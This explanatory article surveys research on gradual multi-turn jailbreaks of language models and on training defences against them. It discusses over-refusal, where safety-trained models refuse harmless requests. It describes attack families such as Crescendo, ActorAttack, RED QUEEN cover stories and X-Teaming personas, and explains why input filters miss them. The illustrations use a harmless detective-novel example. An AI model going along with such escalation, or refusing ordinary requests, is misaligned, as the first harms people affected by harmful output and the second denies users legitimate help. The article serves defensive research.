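# Training language models on multi-turn preference data to resist gradual jailbreaks

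## How gradual jailbreaks work and how models are trained to refuse them

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions that would help someone build a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. In a gradual multi-turn jailbreak, the user approaches the harmful content over several messages, each of which looks acceptable on its own, and the model ends up supplying what it would have refused at the start. The user can do this through an ordinary chat window, without access to the model's internals.

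Safety training has made single-message jailbreaks much harder. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models reliably refuse a harmful request when it comes directly, but the same request spread over a conversation still succeeds too often. One way to close this gap is to train on whole conversations, not only on isolated harmful questions, and to supply a good reply at the point where the conversation becomes dangerous. Research groups have published such datasets and methods since 2024. Most use the same two kinds of training data and involve the same few design choices.

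### A question refused at once and answered after four turns

In a harmless example of a gradual jailbreak, a publisher has trained its reading assistant never to reveal the murderer in a certain detective novel. The assistant refuses when a reader asks outright. Another reader starts by asking how detective novels of the period usually hid the culprit, and the assistant explains. The reader then asks which characters in this novel fit the pattern, and the assistant names three. In the third message, the reader asks where each of them was on the night of the crime, and the assistant's reply gives two of them an alibi. Finally, the reader asks what happens to the remaining character in the last chapter, and the assistant's answer reveals the murderer.

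The dialogue context of a reply is every message up to and including the user message that the model is answering. In this example, the context of the last reply contains four questions and three answers. The fourth turn is the direct-harm turn, because the reply there would itself contain the forbidden content. The third is a latent-risk turn, because a list of alibis is harmless alone but the fourth question depends on it.

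Suppose the publisher installs a filter that reads each incoming message by itself. The fourth message asks about "the remaining one" without mentioning a murderer or a crime, and only the assistant's earlier text shows what that phrase refers to. No threshold would help much, because a filter strict enough to block this message would also block every reader with an innocent question about the last chapter.

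Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, pointed out that single-message jailbreaks often contain recognisably malicious text, so an input filter can block them once they are known. A conversation built from innocuous questions gives the filter little to detect. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, found that the messages in their own multi-turn attack got past Llama Guard 2, Meta's classifier for unsafe text. Output filters have a better chance of catching such attacks, since the final reply may be recognisably harmful by itself. In the manual tests by Russinovich and colleagues, an output filter intervened on two of ten tasks with Google's Gemini Pro.

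### Why the model itself goes along

A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a gradual jailbreak because it lacks the earlier messages. Missing context doesn't explain why the model still answers, since its input includes the whole conversation.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network for an explanation of why these jailbreaks work. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, its internal representations, and a small classifier called a probe can learn to separate harmful from harmless text using these numbers. The researchers trained probes on single questions with their answers, and the probes classified more than 99% of unseen examples correctly. They then took five successful multi-turn jailbreaks, kept the final harmful reply fixed word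 for word, and varied how many of the preceding turns they included in the model's input. As they added turns, the probes classified less and less of the reply as harmful, and the sharpest drop usually came with the first added turn. With the full conversation included, the reply's representations were closer to those of the harmless examples than to those of the harmful ones.

This would explain why defences built on single messages transfer poorly to multi-turn attacks. One of the models in the study was trained with "circuit breakers", a form of fine-tuning that pushes the model's representations of harmful answers away from their original direction to disrupt those answers. Earlier work had found that circuit breakers cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8% on average. In the tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, 54.2% of automated multi-turn attacks on the same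 model counted as successes. That figure is somewhat imprecise because they found that the automatic scoring did not always match their own definition of success. They also offer their account only as a possible explanation, and five conversations and two versions of one small model (Llama-3-8B) are limited evidence for a general theory.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also passed the same history to the model as one block of user text, and the probe readings stayed nearly the same. This suggests that the content of the context matters but who wrote it hardly does, whereas Russinovich and colleagues had suggested that a model follows patterns in recent text, especially text it generated itself.

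Adding turns does little on its own to make a jailbreak succeed. *Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of extra turns from the effect of hiding the user's purpose behind an invented scenario. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of direct requests, and padding the request with empty exchanges raised this only to 0.9%. Hiding the purpose within a single message raised it to 64.7%, and hiding it over three turns raised it to 87.6%. On the small Llama3-8B, however, spreading the scenario over three turns lowered the rate from 36.8% to 13.4%, perhaps because the model lost track of the story. A dataset of long conversations therefore contains gradual jailbreaks only if the earlier turns change how the last request reads.

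Ma and colleagues attribute the weakness to the opening words of the reply. They build on earlier findings that safety training changes a model's behaviour almost entirely in the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of its answer. Once a reply opens with a refusal, it stays one, but the model tends to continue a helpful opening as if it had had no safety training. After three friendly and useful answers, a fourth naturally opens the same way. This account is compatible with the one based on representations, and both imply that training must include refusals or other safe replies in the kind of context where the attack occurs.

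### Attack families

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that share one way of escalating. Four of them recur in the training data.

Crescendo builds on the model's own earlier answers. Russinovich and colleagues introduced it in April 2024, and it got past the safety training of every model they tested on nearly every task. ActorAttack approaches a harmful topic through people, books or movements connected with it. Ren and colleagues published it in October 2024, later renamed it ActorBreaker, and also used it to generate safety training data. Role play places the request inside a character or an invented situation. Single-message jailbreaks used such fictional framings by 2023, and several multi-turn methods adopted them in 2024. Question splitting divides a harmful question into parts that look innocent separately. Imposter.AI, a 2024 method, developed this idea for conversations.

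The boundaries are loose, and other papers draw them differently. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025), a test set of 4,053 conversations in Chinese and English, distinguishes seven strategies, including role play, a gradual change of topic, a chain of false arguments, and a series of questions that probes increasingly sensitive ground. How much of this variety a dataset covers matters for training. Ren and colleagues criticise earlier multi-turn attacks for relying on fixed templates and a few seed examples. Training data made from such attacks would be equally narrow, while people who write jailbreaks by hand are not limited to those templates and examples.

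Attacks can also be scripted or adaptive. A scripted attack sends fixed user messages whatever the model replies, while an adaptive attack chooses each message based on the model's last answer. Russinovich and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks make multi-turn training data awkward to build, because the later messages depend on what one particular model said earlier. A dataset builder can reuse stored conversations, but the model being trained might never have produced their assistant turns. Generating new conversations with that model avoids this problem, but it takes more work and the data becomes outdated as the model changes.

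### Written refusals and preference pairs

Given a set of such conversations, there are two standard ways to train on them.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), somebody writes the reply that the model should have given, or has another model write it, and training raises the probability of that reply. Let $c$ stand for the dialogue context, $y$ for the written reply, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid c)$ for the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns to $y$ after $c$. For one example, SFT minimises

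$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid c).$$

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is a sum over the tokens of $y$. The model conditions on the earlier turns, but their tokens add no terms to the sum. In the detective novel example, $c$ would be the conversation up to the fourth question, and $y$ would be a polite refusal to discuss the last chapter.

A preference pair adds a second reply to the same context and marks one of the two as better. Here, the worse reply would be the one that gives the ending away. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) mentions a practical advantage of pairs, which is that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. In jailbreak research, the worse reply takes almost no extra work to get, since every successful attack ends in one.

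Unlike preference training, SFT has no loss term for the reply to avoid. Raising the probability of a refusal lowers the total probability of all other replies, but the loss doesn't target the harmful answer in particular. A preference pair includes the harmful answer as the rejected reply, so the loss directly penalizes its probability.

### The DPO loss for a conversation

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the usual way to train on pairs. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a reward model to predict human preferences, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, without changing the language model too much. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a single training stage can replace both.

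Their argument starts from the best possible solution to the reward problem. If $r(c,y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ in context $c$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, the optimal model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(c,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the penalty for drifting from the frozen copy, and $Z(c)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(c,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$. The constant $Z(c)$ is a sum over every possible reply and is expensive even to estimate. But a standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the difference between the rewards of two replies. When both replies answer the same context, $Z(c)$ appears in both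 rewards and cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the model and its frozen copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid c)} \right) \right]$$

In this formula:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
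- $c$ is the dialogue context, $y^+$ the better reply and $y^-$ the worse one.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its frozen copy.
- $\beta$ scales the comparison with the frozen copy.
- $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin. It measures how far training has moved the model towards the better reply and away from the worse one.

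Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the margin is 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training raises the log-probability of the safe reply in a pair by 5 and lowers that of the unsafe reply by 10, the margin becomes $0.1 \times (5 - (-10)) = 1.5$ and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(1.5) \approx 0.20$. The safe reply is then about 148 times as likely as before, and the unsafe reply about 1/22,000 as likely.

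The pair's influence shrinks as the model learns to rank it correctly. Rafailov and colleagues show that the training loss weights each pair's gradient in proportion to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. In the example, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.18, so pairs that the model still ranks wrongly dominate later training.

$Z(c)$ cancels only if both replies share the same context, so two conversations that diverged at the second turn do not form an ordinary DPO pair at the fourth. The loss also depends only on the difference between the changes in the two replies' log-probabilities. If the safe reply's log-probability had fallen by 5 and the unsafe reply's by 20, the margin would again have been 1.5 and the loss 0.20. Training can therefore reduce the loss while making both replies less likely, and the loss does not control what the model produces instead.

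### Conversational preference data before the attacks

Preference data from conversations is older than both DPO and Crescendo. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the dataset now known as HH-RLHF was collected. Crowdworkers chatted with a model from the AI company Anthropic. At each model turn they chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In one half of the project, the workers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply, while in the other half they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons.

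The data had multi-turn contexts and a preference pair at each turn, which is the format that later defences use. But the workers followed their own intuitions about what to ask and what counted as harmful, and nobody planned an escalation in which early turns prepared for a later one.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their collection method also kept the models from seeing sophisticated answers to harmful requests beyond the first turn, because workers always continued from the worse reply and the conversations deteriorated. A bare "I can't answer that" was enough for a good harmlessness score. Early versions of the model gave stock responses to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. They had hoped for something closer to a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains what is wrong with a request and tries to talk the user out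 of it. They advised others to have workers choose the better reply instead.

### Three choices in every dataset

That experience already contains most of the decisions that the builder of a multi-turn safety dataset faces.

Ma and colleagues train only on the direct-harm turn, where the reply does the damage. They argue that the earlier turns of an attack are mostly easy and innocent, so a training signal spread over all of them would mainly reward good behaviour where that is already easy. Training on latent-risk turns as well might help, because by the last turn the context already favours a helpful answer, and a more careful reply earlier might have prevented that. However, a latent-risk turn looks like an ordinary question, such as one about alibis in a novel, and usually is one.

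The builder must also decide what the better reply is. A refusal is easy to write and check. A redirection declines the harmful part and offers something related. A helpful safe answer meets the legitimate need behind the question and leaves out only what would feed the later request. Redirections and helpful safe answers are more useful to honest users but harder to verify. When Ma and colleagues built a training reward from a simple rule that compares the model's stated decision with the correct one, they had to drop redirection from that version. With redirection included, a harmful conversation had two acceptable decisions, and the rule allowed only one. The better reply also depends on the turn. A refusal suits the direct-harm turn, but at a latent-risk turn it would train the model to refuse ordinary questions.

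Finally, the builder has to decide which harmless conversations to mix in. Without any, the model can learn to refuse everything. Adding only short harmless questions does not solve the problem, because if every long conversation ends in a refusal and every short one in a helpful answer, the model can learn to refuse based on length alone. Ma and colleagues therefore matched their harmless dialogues to the attacks in surface form and number of turns, and mixed the two in equal parts. Of the three decisions, this one is probably the least visible in a headline result, since a model that refuses all long conversations would still score very well on a test made only of attacks.

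### Measuring safety and its cost

The standard measure of a defence is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that end in a harmful reply. Some researchers instead report the safe rate, the share of attack conversations whose final reply is harmless. Two ASRs are comparable only if the attackers had similar freedom. For example, Jiang and colleagues gave each model a complete scripted conversation and scored its answer, whereas the automated attacker in the study by Bullwinkel and colleagues had up to ten turns and could take back a message and try again up to ten times.

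With thousands of replies to check, the judge that decides whether each one is harmful is nearly always another model or a trained classifier. Judges can be badly wrong. Jiang and colleagues compared several automatic judges with three people who labeled 100 attack replies and agreed on all of them. Llama Guard, an earlier version of the classifier mentioned above, missed 75% of the harmful replies. GPT-4o with a judging prompt from earlier work missed 72%, and a classifier trained on HH-RLHF data missed all of them. The models under attack tended to add disclaimers, such as saying that a plan was fictional, which misled the judges. A new prompt that asked whether a reply contained a detailed plan lowered the miss rate to 6%.

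Errors this large can exceed the effect of a defence. The reported error rates imply that about two thirds of the replies in the sample were harmful, but that Llama Guard would have given an ASR near 18%. Judges have improved since, but Ma and colleagues compared several in 2026 and found that they still agreed only moderately on individual replies. They caution against treating any single judge's ASR as the true rate.

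A model can achieve a low ASR by refusing everything, so a fair test must also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The most common measure is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a handwritten set of questions. Of these, 250 are safe questions of ten types that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft. Another 200 are close counterparts that a model should refuse, included to catch models that comply with everything. *XSTest* distinguishes full refusal from partial refusal, in which the model both declines and answers. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, the figures were 14% and 15.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute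 the over-refusal to excessive sensitivity to particular words.

Every XSTest question is a single English sentence with no conversation before it. The test can therefore detect when safety training has made a model refuse harmless questions containing the word "kill", but not when a refusal is caused only by earlier messages, such as one in the twelfth message of a harmless discussion of a crime novel.

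## RED QUEEN Guard: preference pairs built from one scripted attack

In September 2024, Jiang and colleagues released RED QUEEN Guard, a set of 11,200 preference pairs made from their own multi-turn attack, and used it to train three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 with DPO. This was the first clear test of preference training on multi-turn attack data. The training worked almost perfectly against the attack that supplied the data. How well it works against anything else is harder to say, and most of the evidence came later from other groups.

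### One story in forty versions

In the RED QUEEN attack, the user poses as someone who wants to prevent harm. For example, a reader might tell the publisher's reading assistant that a colleague is planning to spoil the novel for their book club, and ask how to stop it. After getting some advice, the reader asks for an example of what the colleague might say, to recognise it in time. A realistic example would give away the murderer. In the actual dataset, the other person is planning a crime or another harmful act, and the example would be a usable plan.

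The scripts give the user one of ten roles. Five are occupations, such as teacher, detective or priest, and the other five are private people worried about someone, such as a friend, neighbour or son. Each role has scripts of four lengths (a single message, or three, four or five turns), which makes 40 scenarios. Every scenario has a blank for the harmful act, which Jiang and colleagues filled with acts from 14 categories of harm to produce about 56,000 conversations. The assistant's earlier replies are also scripted.

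The coverage is less even than it looks from these numbers. Against GPT-4o, the detective scripts succeeded in 97.5% of cases and the teacher scripts in 60.8%. Some categories hardly fit the story. For hate speech, for example, the script has to be about uncovering a secret plan to say something offensive, which is not very believable. In categories that call for words or opinions, models often responded with a harmless plan for researching the topic.

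### The cover story matters more than the turns

The experiment that separated hidden purpose from number of turns covered ten models, and GPT-4o, the earlier example, was an extreme case. On average, a direct request succeeded about 4% of the time, and the same request succeeded about 5% of the time after some empty exchanges. Putting the cover story into a single message raised the average to 32%, and spreading it over three turns raised it to 40%. The effect of the extra turns varied widely between models. The success rate rose from 20.4% to 52.4% for Llama 3 70B but fell for three of the ten models, including GPT-4o-mini.

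The attack therefore works mostly because of its cover story. A model trained on these conversations can succeed by learning to distrust people who ask for an example of the crime they say they are preventing. It needs to learn less about how a conversation escalates, because the scripts name the harmful act in the first message. Crescendo, by contrast, opens with an abstract question and gradually narrows towards the harmful content.

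Because the padding contained only a repeated request and a stock greeting, the experiment is a fair test of length alone. It provides little evidence about attacks in which each answer supplies material for the next question, so it doesn't show that escalation is unimportant in general.

### How the pairs were made

Jiang and colleagues sampled 20 successful attack conversations for each combination of 40 scenarios and 14 harm categories, for a total of 11,200 pairs. The rejected reply in each pair is the harmful answer Llama 3.1 70B gave.

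The preferred reply comes from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. That model was no safer by default, and about half of the attacks succeeded against it. To get safe replies, the researchers added an instruction warning that the user seemed to want a harmful plan. It told the model to refuse, explain why the act was illegal and relate its answer to the user's role. Training on these replies teaches a model to respond as the 405B model did with the warning, but without needing the warning itself.

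All the pairs concern the direct-harm turn, and the preferred reply is always a refusal with an explanation. The set contains no harmless conversations. A quarter of the pairs may be single-turn, because reaching the total of 11,200 requires all 40 scenarios, and ten of those are the single-message versions.

The training was light, with three passes over the data using LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones.

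### Results on the same attack

The researchers tested the trained models on 5,539 RED QUEEN conversations held out from training, about a tenth of the full set. They checked for side effects with MMLU-Pro, a set of reasoning questions from 14 subject areas, and AlpacaEval, which measures how often, as a percentage, a judge model picks the tested model's answer to an ordinary instruction over one from a version of GPT-4.

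| Model | Training data | ASR (%) | MMLU-Pro | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none added | 19.8 | 48.3 | 27.8 |
| | RED QUEEN Guard | 1.2 | 48.3 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | none added | 37.9 | 55.1 | 34.9 |
| | RED QUEEN Guard | 1.3 | 55.1 | 36.8 |
| | RED QUEEN Guard and HH-RLHF | 26.0 | 55.0 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | none added | 50.2 | 64.5 | 32.0 |
| | RED QUEEN Guard | 0.1 | 64.2 | 32.1 |

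The abstract gives the resulting ASR as "below 1%", but this is true only of the 405B model, and the other two ended slightly above 1%. The difference matters little in practice, but readers are likely to repeat the abstract's figure.

Before training, the larger models were more vulnerable. Jiang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following an invented situation and writing plans, whereas small models sometimes produce meaningless plans. Some of the 8B model's apparent safety before training was therefore probably incompetence. After training, the largest model had the lowest ASR.

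The general ability scores barely changed. The biggest loss was 1.8 points on AlpacaEval for the 8B model, and the 70B model gained about as much.

### Why did HH-RLHF make the result worse?

For the 70B model, the researchers also tried mixing RED QUEEN Guard with 11,512 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker dataset. The mixture lowered the ASR only to 26.0%, compared with 1.3% for RED QUEEN Guard alone. The researchers suggest that this is because HH-RLHF relies on its workers' subjective intuitions and has no consistent safety objective, and because its objectives conflict with those of RED QUEEN Guard.

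There is good evidence for the first as a description of the data. Bai and colleagues, who collected it, found that their own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited 4,200 of the replies that workers had marked as more harmless. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by misunderstanding the question or producing gibberish. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had picked them because the alternative was worse.

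But inconsistent labels explain only why a model would learn little from HH-RLHF, not why HH-RLHF would undo what the model learns from 11,200 other pairs, since random errors should mostly slow training down.

The second explanation fits better, and the audit makes it more specific. When both replies in a pair are harmful, DPO still raises the probability of one relative to the other. Many HH-RLHF pairs therefore reward a mildly harmful answer where RED QUEEN Guard would reward a refusal, so the two datasets do conflict. The size of the conflict is still puzzling, because crowdworkers' chats from 2022 look nothing like the RED QUEEN scripts, and one would expect a 70B model to tell them apart and learn a different response to each.

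The training procedure may partly explain the result. From each training run, the researchers kept the model version with the lowest loss on a portion of the training data. If that portion contained both kinds of pairs, noisy HH-RLHF labels could have pushed the loss up early, so that the researchers kept a version that had not yet learned much from the RED QUEEN pairs. This is a conjecture, and a run on HH-RLHF alone or a mixture with only its acceptable replies would have helped to test it. Jiang and colleagues decided against training on HH-RLHF alone because Bai and colleagues had found that such training can make small models less capable. Since they tested only one mixture on one model, the result is a reason to check older safety data before adding it, but it does not establish a cause.

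### Why a near-zero rate is weak evidence

No test conversation repeats a training conversation, but all of them come from the same 40 scenarios. A test conversation may have the same role, user wording and earlier assistant replies as a training conversation, and differ only in the act that fills the blank. An ASR near 1% therefore shows that the model has learned to refuse these scripts, but not whether it recognises the scripts themselves or looks for a hidden purpose in any conversation. Holding out some roles, for example by training on teachers and detectives and testing on priests and neighbours, would have made the test somewhat harder within the same dataset.

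A fixed script is also a weak form of the attack. *AVISE* (2026) ran RED QUEEN scripts against nine newer open models. Fewer than one in ten runs produced a harmful reply when the messages were fixed, but nearly half did when a small language model adapted the later messages to the target's answers. Later defences such as *MTSA* (2025) train an attacker model to generate their conversations.

How the pairs were built is another reason for caution. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts and varied only the source of the replies. Protection against jailbreaks was worst when a stronger model wrote the preferred reply and the model in training wrote the rejected one. It was best when the model in training wrote both and a separate reward model ranked them. With GPT-4o as the stronger model,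 the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could easily separate preferred from rejected replies. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were learning differences of style instead of what makes a reply safe.

In the pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, the rejected reply also comes from the model itself and the preferred one from a larger Llama model. The two replies also look very different, since one is a plan and the other is a refusal that mentions the user's job. A model could lower the loss simply by learning not to write plans in this setting. Wang and colleagues used single-message jailbreaks, so their finding may not carry over to conversations. If the 70B model did take a shortcut, it was enough to stop RED QUEEN, but it might not stop attacks that look different.

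*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether this training transfers to other attacks. As a baseline for its own defence, it retrained Llama 3.1 8B on the released RED QUEEN Guard pairs and ran seven multi-turn attacks on the model, each with 120 harmful requests. The average ASR fell from 74.9% to 37.5%, with Crescendo falling from 74.2% to 20.8% and ActorAttack from 45.0% to 9.2%. The average is still much worse than 1.2%, but it shows more transfer than one might expect from ten roles and a single story.

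The exception was ICON, a 2026 attack that hides the request inside a forged document. Its ASR fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, a drop small enough to be chance with 120 requests. This is surprising because ICON also uses a false context to make the request seem legitimate. If the pairs had taught the model to recognize cover stories in general, ICON's ASR should have been among those that fell most.

A simpler explanation for much of the transfer is that the model had become more likely to refuse. Jiang and colleagues could not have noticed this because they did not test the trained models for over-refusal. They used some XSTest questions, but only to check their judge. MMLU-Pro and AlpacaEval consist mostly of requests that no model would refuse, so stable scores there are compatible with a large increase in false refusals.

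Miah and colleagues measured such an increase. The share of requests that the model answered in full fell from 93.2% to 71.1% on PHTest, a set of 2,077 harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects, and from 92.8% to 86.4% on the safe questions of XSTest. General reluctance can't fully explain the near-zero ASR, since it would presumably have helped against ICON as well, but the near-zero ASR clearly came with a loss of helpfulness that the original tests didn't detect.

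Even these figures leave out the users most likely to be wrongly refused. PHTest, like XSTest, has only single messages, while RED QUEEN Guard trains refusals at the end of conversations with worried teachers, parents and neighbours. A parent who really has found something alarming in a son's room and asks over several messages what to look out for would begin much as the scripts do. The training pairs include no helpful reply to such a parent.

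## SafeMTData and XGuard-Train: refusals placed inside planned attacks

The RED QUEEN conversations all follow the same story. SafeMTData, released in October 2024, a month after RED QUEEN Guard, and XGuard-Train, released in April 2025, are more varied because a language model planned a separate attack for each harmful request. Both contain written refusals for supervised fine-tuning but no rejected replies, and later papers on preference methods use them as baselines. Each dataset comes from a different attack method, so researchers can train a model on one and test it against the method behind the other.

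### Planning an attack around related people and things

Ren and colleagues made SafeMTData with ActorAttack, their attack that approaches a harmful topic through people and things connected with it. Drawing on the sociologist Bruno Latour's theory of networks, they sort these people and things into six kinds: those that create, carry out, distribute, receive, facilitate or regulate the harmful thing.

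In the detective novel example, an attacker who wants the murderer's name might ask about a critic who reviewed the book. The conversation would start with her career, move to her opinion of the ending, and finish with exactly what she found implausible about it. A second conversation might seek the same name by asking about the film adaptation.

The attacking model plans the sequence of topics, then writes all the user messages in advance, making up the target's answers as it goes. An optional step revises the messages based on the target's actual answers. Across five models, the average ASR was 72.7% without this step and 81.2% with it, so conversations written without any contact with the target worked nearly as well. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because models learn from similar text and therefore give similar answers. If they are right, training on stored conversations is less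 of a problem than it might seem, because the assistant turns resemble what the model in training would have written.

### The refusal goes where the harm first appears

For the training data, Ren and colleagues took 600 harmful instructions that do not overlap with HarmBench, the standard collection of harmful requests they test on. One open model, WizardLM-2-8x22B, attacked another, DeepSeek's chat model, along three paths per instruction. A judge model then found the first turn where the DeepSeek model gave harmful content, and the researchers put a refusal there, also written by the DeepSeek model.

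This rule finds the direct-harm turn by checking the target model's replies. In a RED QUEEN script, the harmful request always comes last, but in an ActorAttack conversation the target may produce the harmful content at the third of five questions, and a refusal at the fifth would be too late. The earlier replies are left unchanged, so the model trains on conversations where ordinary questions are answered and only the harmful one is refused.

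However, the position of the refusal depends on the judge. Ren and colleagues score replies from 1 to 5 and count an attack as successful only at 5. They do not say whether they used the same threshold to place the refusals. If they did, a reply that scored 4, which contains prohibited content but does not fully meet the request, would remain in the training conversation as an acceptable reply.

The size of the dataset is also slightly uncertain. The main text mentions 1,680 safety conversations, but an appendix mentions 1,000 successful attacks. The larger number is probably right for the final dataset, since it is close to three conversations for each of the 600 instructions. It would also fit the public SafeMTData release, whose roughly 2,280 rows could be 1,680 training conversations and 600 rows of attack material.

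*X-Boundary* (2025) later turned SafeMTData into preference pairs for DPO. To get the rejected replies, it sent the questions to a DeepSeek model again and kept the replies that a classifier marked as harmful.

### What the training achieved and what it cost

For each safety conversation, Ren and colleagues added two examples from UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations, to keep the model from learning to refuse everything. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on two amounts of safety data and tested it on mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and short conversations (MT-Bench, which a judge model scores out of 10).

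| Safety conversations | ActorAttack ASR (%) | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 78 | 77.9 | 66.5 | 58.5 | 6.6 |
| 500 | 34 | 75.5 | 66.8 | 55.5 | 6.1 |
| 1,680 | 32 | 73.3 | 66.9 | 52.4 | 6.0 |

The first 500 conversations brought nearly all of the protection. More than tripling that number lowered the ASR by only two points, which could be chance, while the mathematics and programming scores kept falling. Ren and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. They may be right, but the larger run presumably also included more UltraChat data and more training overall. Without a model trained on UltraChat alone, we cannot tell whether the refusals caused the losses or any further fine-tuning would have.

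Ren and colleagues took the one-to-two ratio from the work on circuit breakers and varied only the number of safety conversations. They report no run with a different ratio, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the mixture. Like Jiang and colleagues, they did not measure over-refusal.

The fall in ASR is real, at least for this attack. Ren and colleagues had ten people rate each reply in a sample, then compared the majority verdicts with those of their judge, GPT-4o. For Llama 3 8B before this training, the human raters judged 80% of attacks successful, and GPT-4o judged 74% successful. That six-point difference is small compared with the fall from 78% to 32%, provided that GPT-4o is about as accurate on the trained model.

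It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the multi-turn data. Circuit breakers trained only on single messages lowered the ASR to 28.0%, slightly better than SFT on SafeMTData. Circuit breakers trained on the SafeMTData conversations had the lowest ASR, 16.5%. The conversations therefore helped when the method stayed the same, but changing the method helped at least as much. Ren and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with a separate score for each step of a dialogue for future work.

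### XGuard-Train: changing who asks and why

In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier automated attacks, including ActorAttack, lack the strategic variety of human attackers. Their system combines several models: a planner writes attack plans, an attacker carries on the conversation, and a verifier scores each reply from 1 to 5. A fourth component rewrites messages when the score drops.

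The variety in X-Teaming comes from its planner, GPT-4o. Each plan specifies a persona, a situation, a general approach and an outline of the turns. The planner writes plans in batches, and before each new batch it is given its earlier plans and told to produce something different. For the detective novel, one plan might involve a librarian cataloguing plot devices, another a translator puzzled by a pronoun in the last chapter, and a third a drama teacher who wants to stage the book. ActorAttack mainly varies the topic of the conversation, while X-Teaming also varies who is asking and why.

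Rahman and colleagues measured variety by converting texts into lists of numbers, so that similar texts have similar lists, and subtracting the average similarity from one. By this measure, the X-Teaming plans score 0.702 and the ActorAttack plans 0.278. The comparison is not quite fair, because the X-Teaming plans are full descriptions of persona, situation and approach, while the ActorAttack plans are short notes on an actor and its relation to the topic. Comparing the user messages is fairer and gives a much smaller gap (0.466 against 0.288). Even this may overstate the difference in strategy, because a librarian and a translator who both work towards the last chapter one question at a time differ more in vocabulary than in method.

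To make the training set, Rahman and colleagues drew 10,000 harmful behaviours in 13 risk categories from WildJailbreak, an earlier safety dataset. According to the *X-Teaming* project website, the planner wrote two to five plans for each behaviour, and the target models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The finished set has 30,695 conversations with an average of 5.1 turns, about the same length as in SafeMTData.

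XGuard-Train is about 18 times as large as SafeMTData, almost entirely because it covers more harmful behaviours. It has 3.1 conversations per behaviour, compared with 2.8 in SafeMTData, so training on it exposes a model to hardly any more ways of approaching each behaviour.

When an attack succeeded, the researchers replaced the harmful reply with a "carefully crafted" refusal that was also meant to be helpful. An X-Teaming attack stops as soon as the verifier gives a reply the top score, so in practice the refusal comes at the end of the conversation. As in SafeMTData, replies that fell just short of the top score may remain in the earlier turns.

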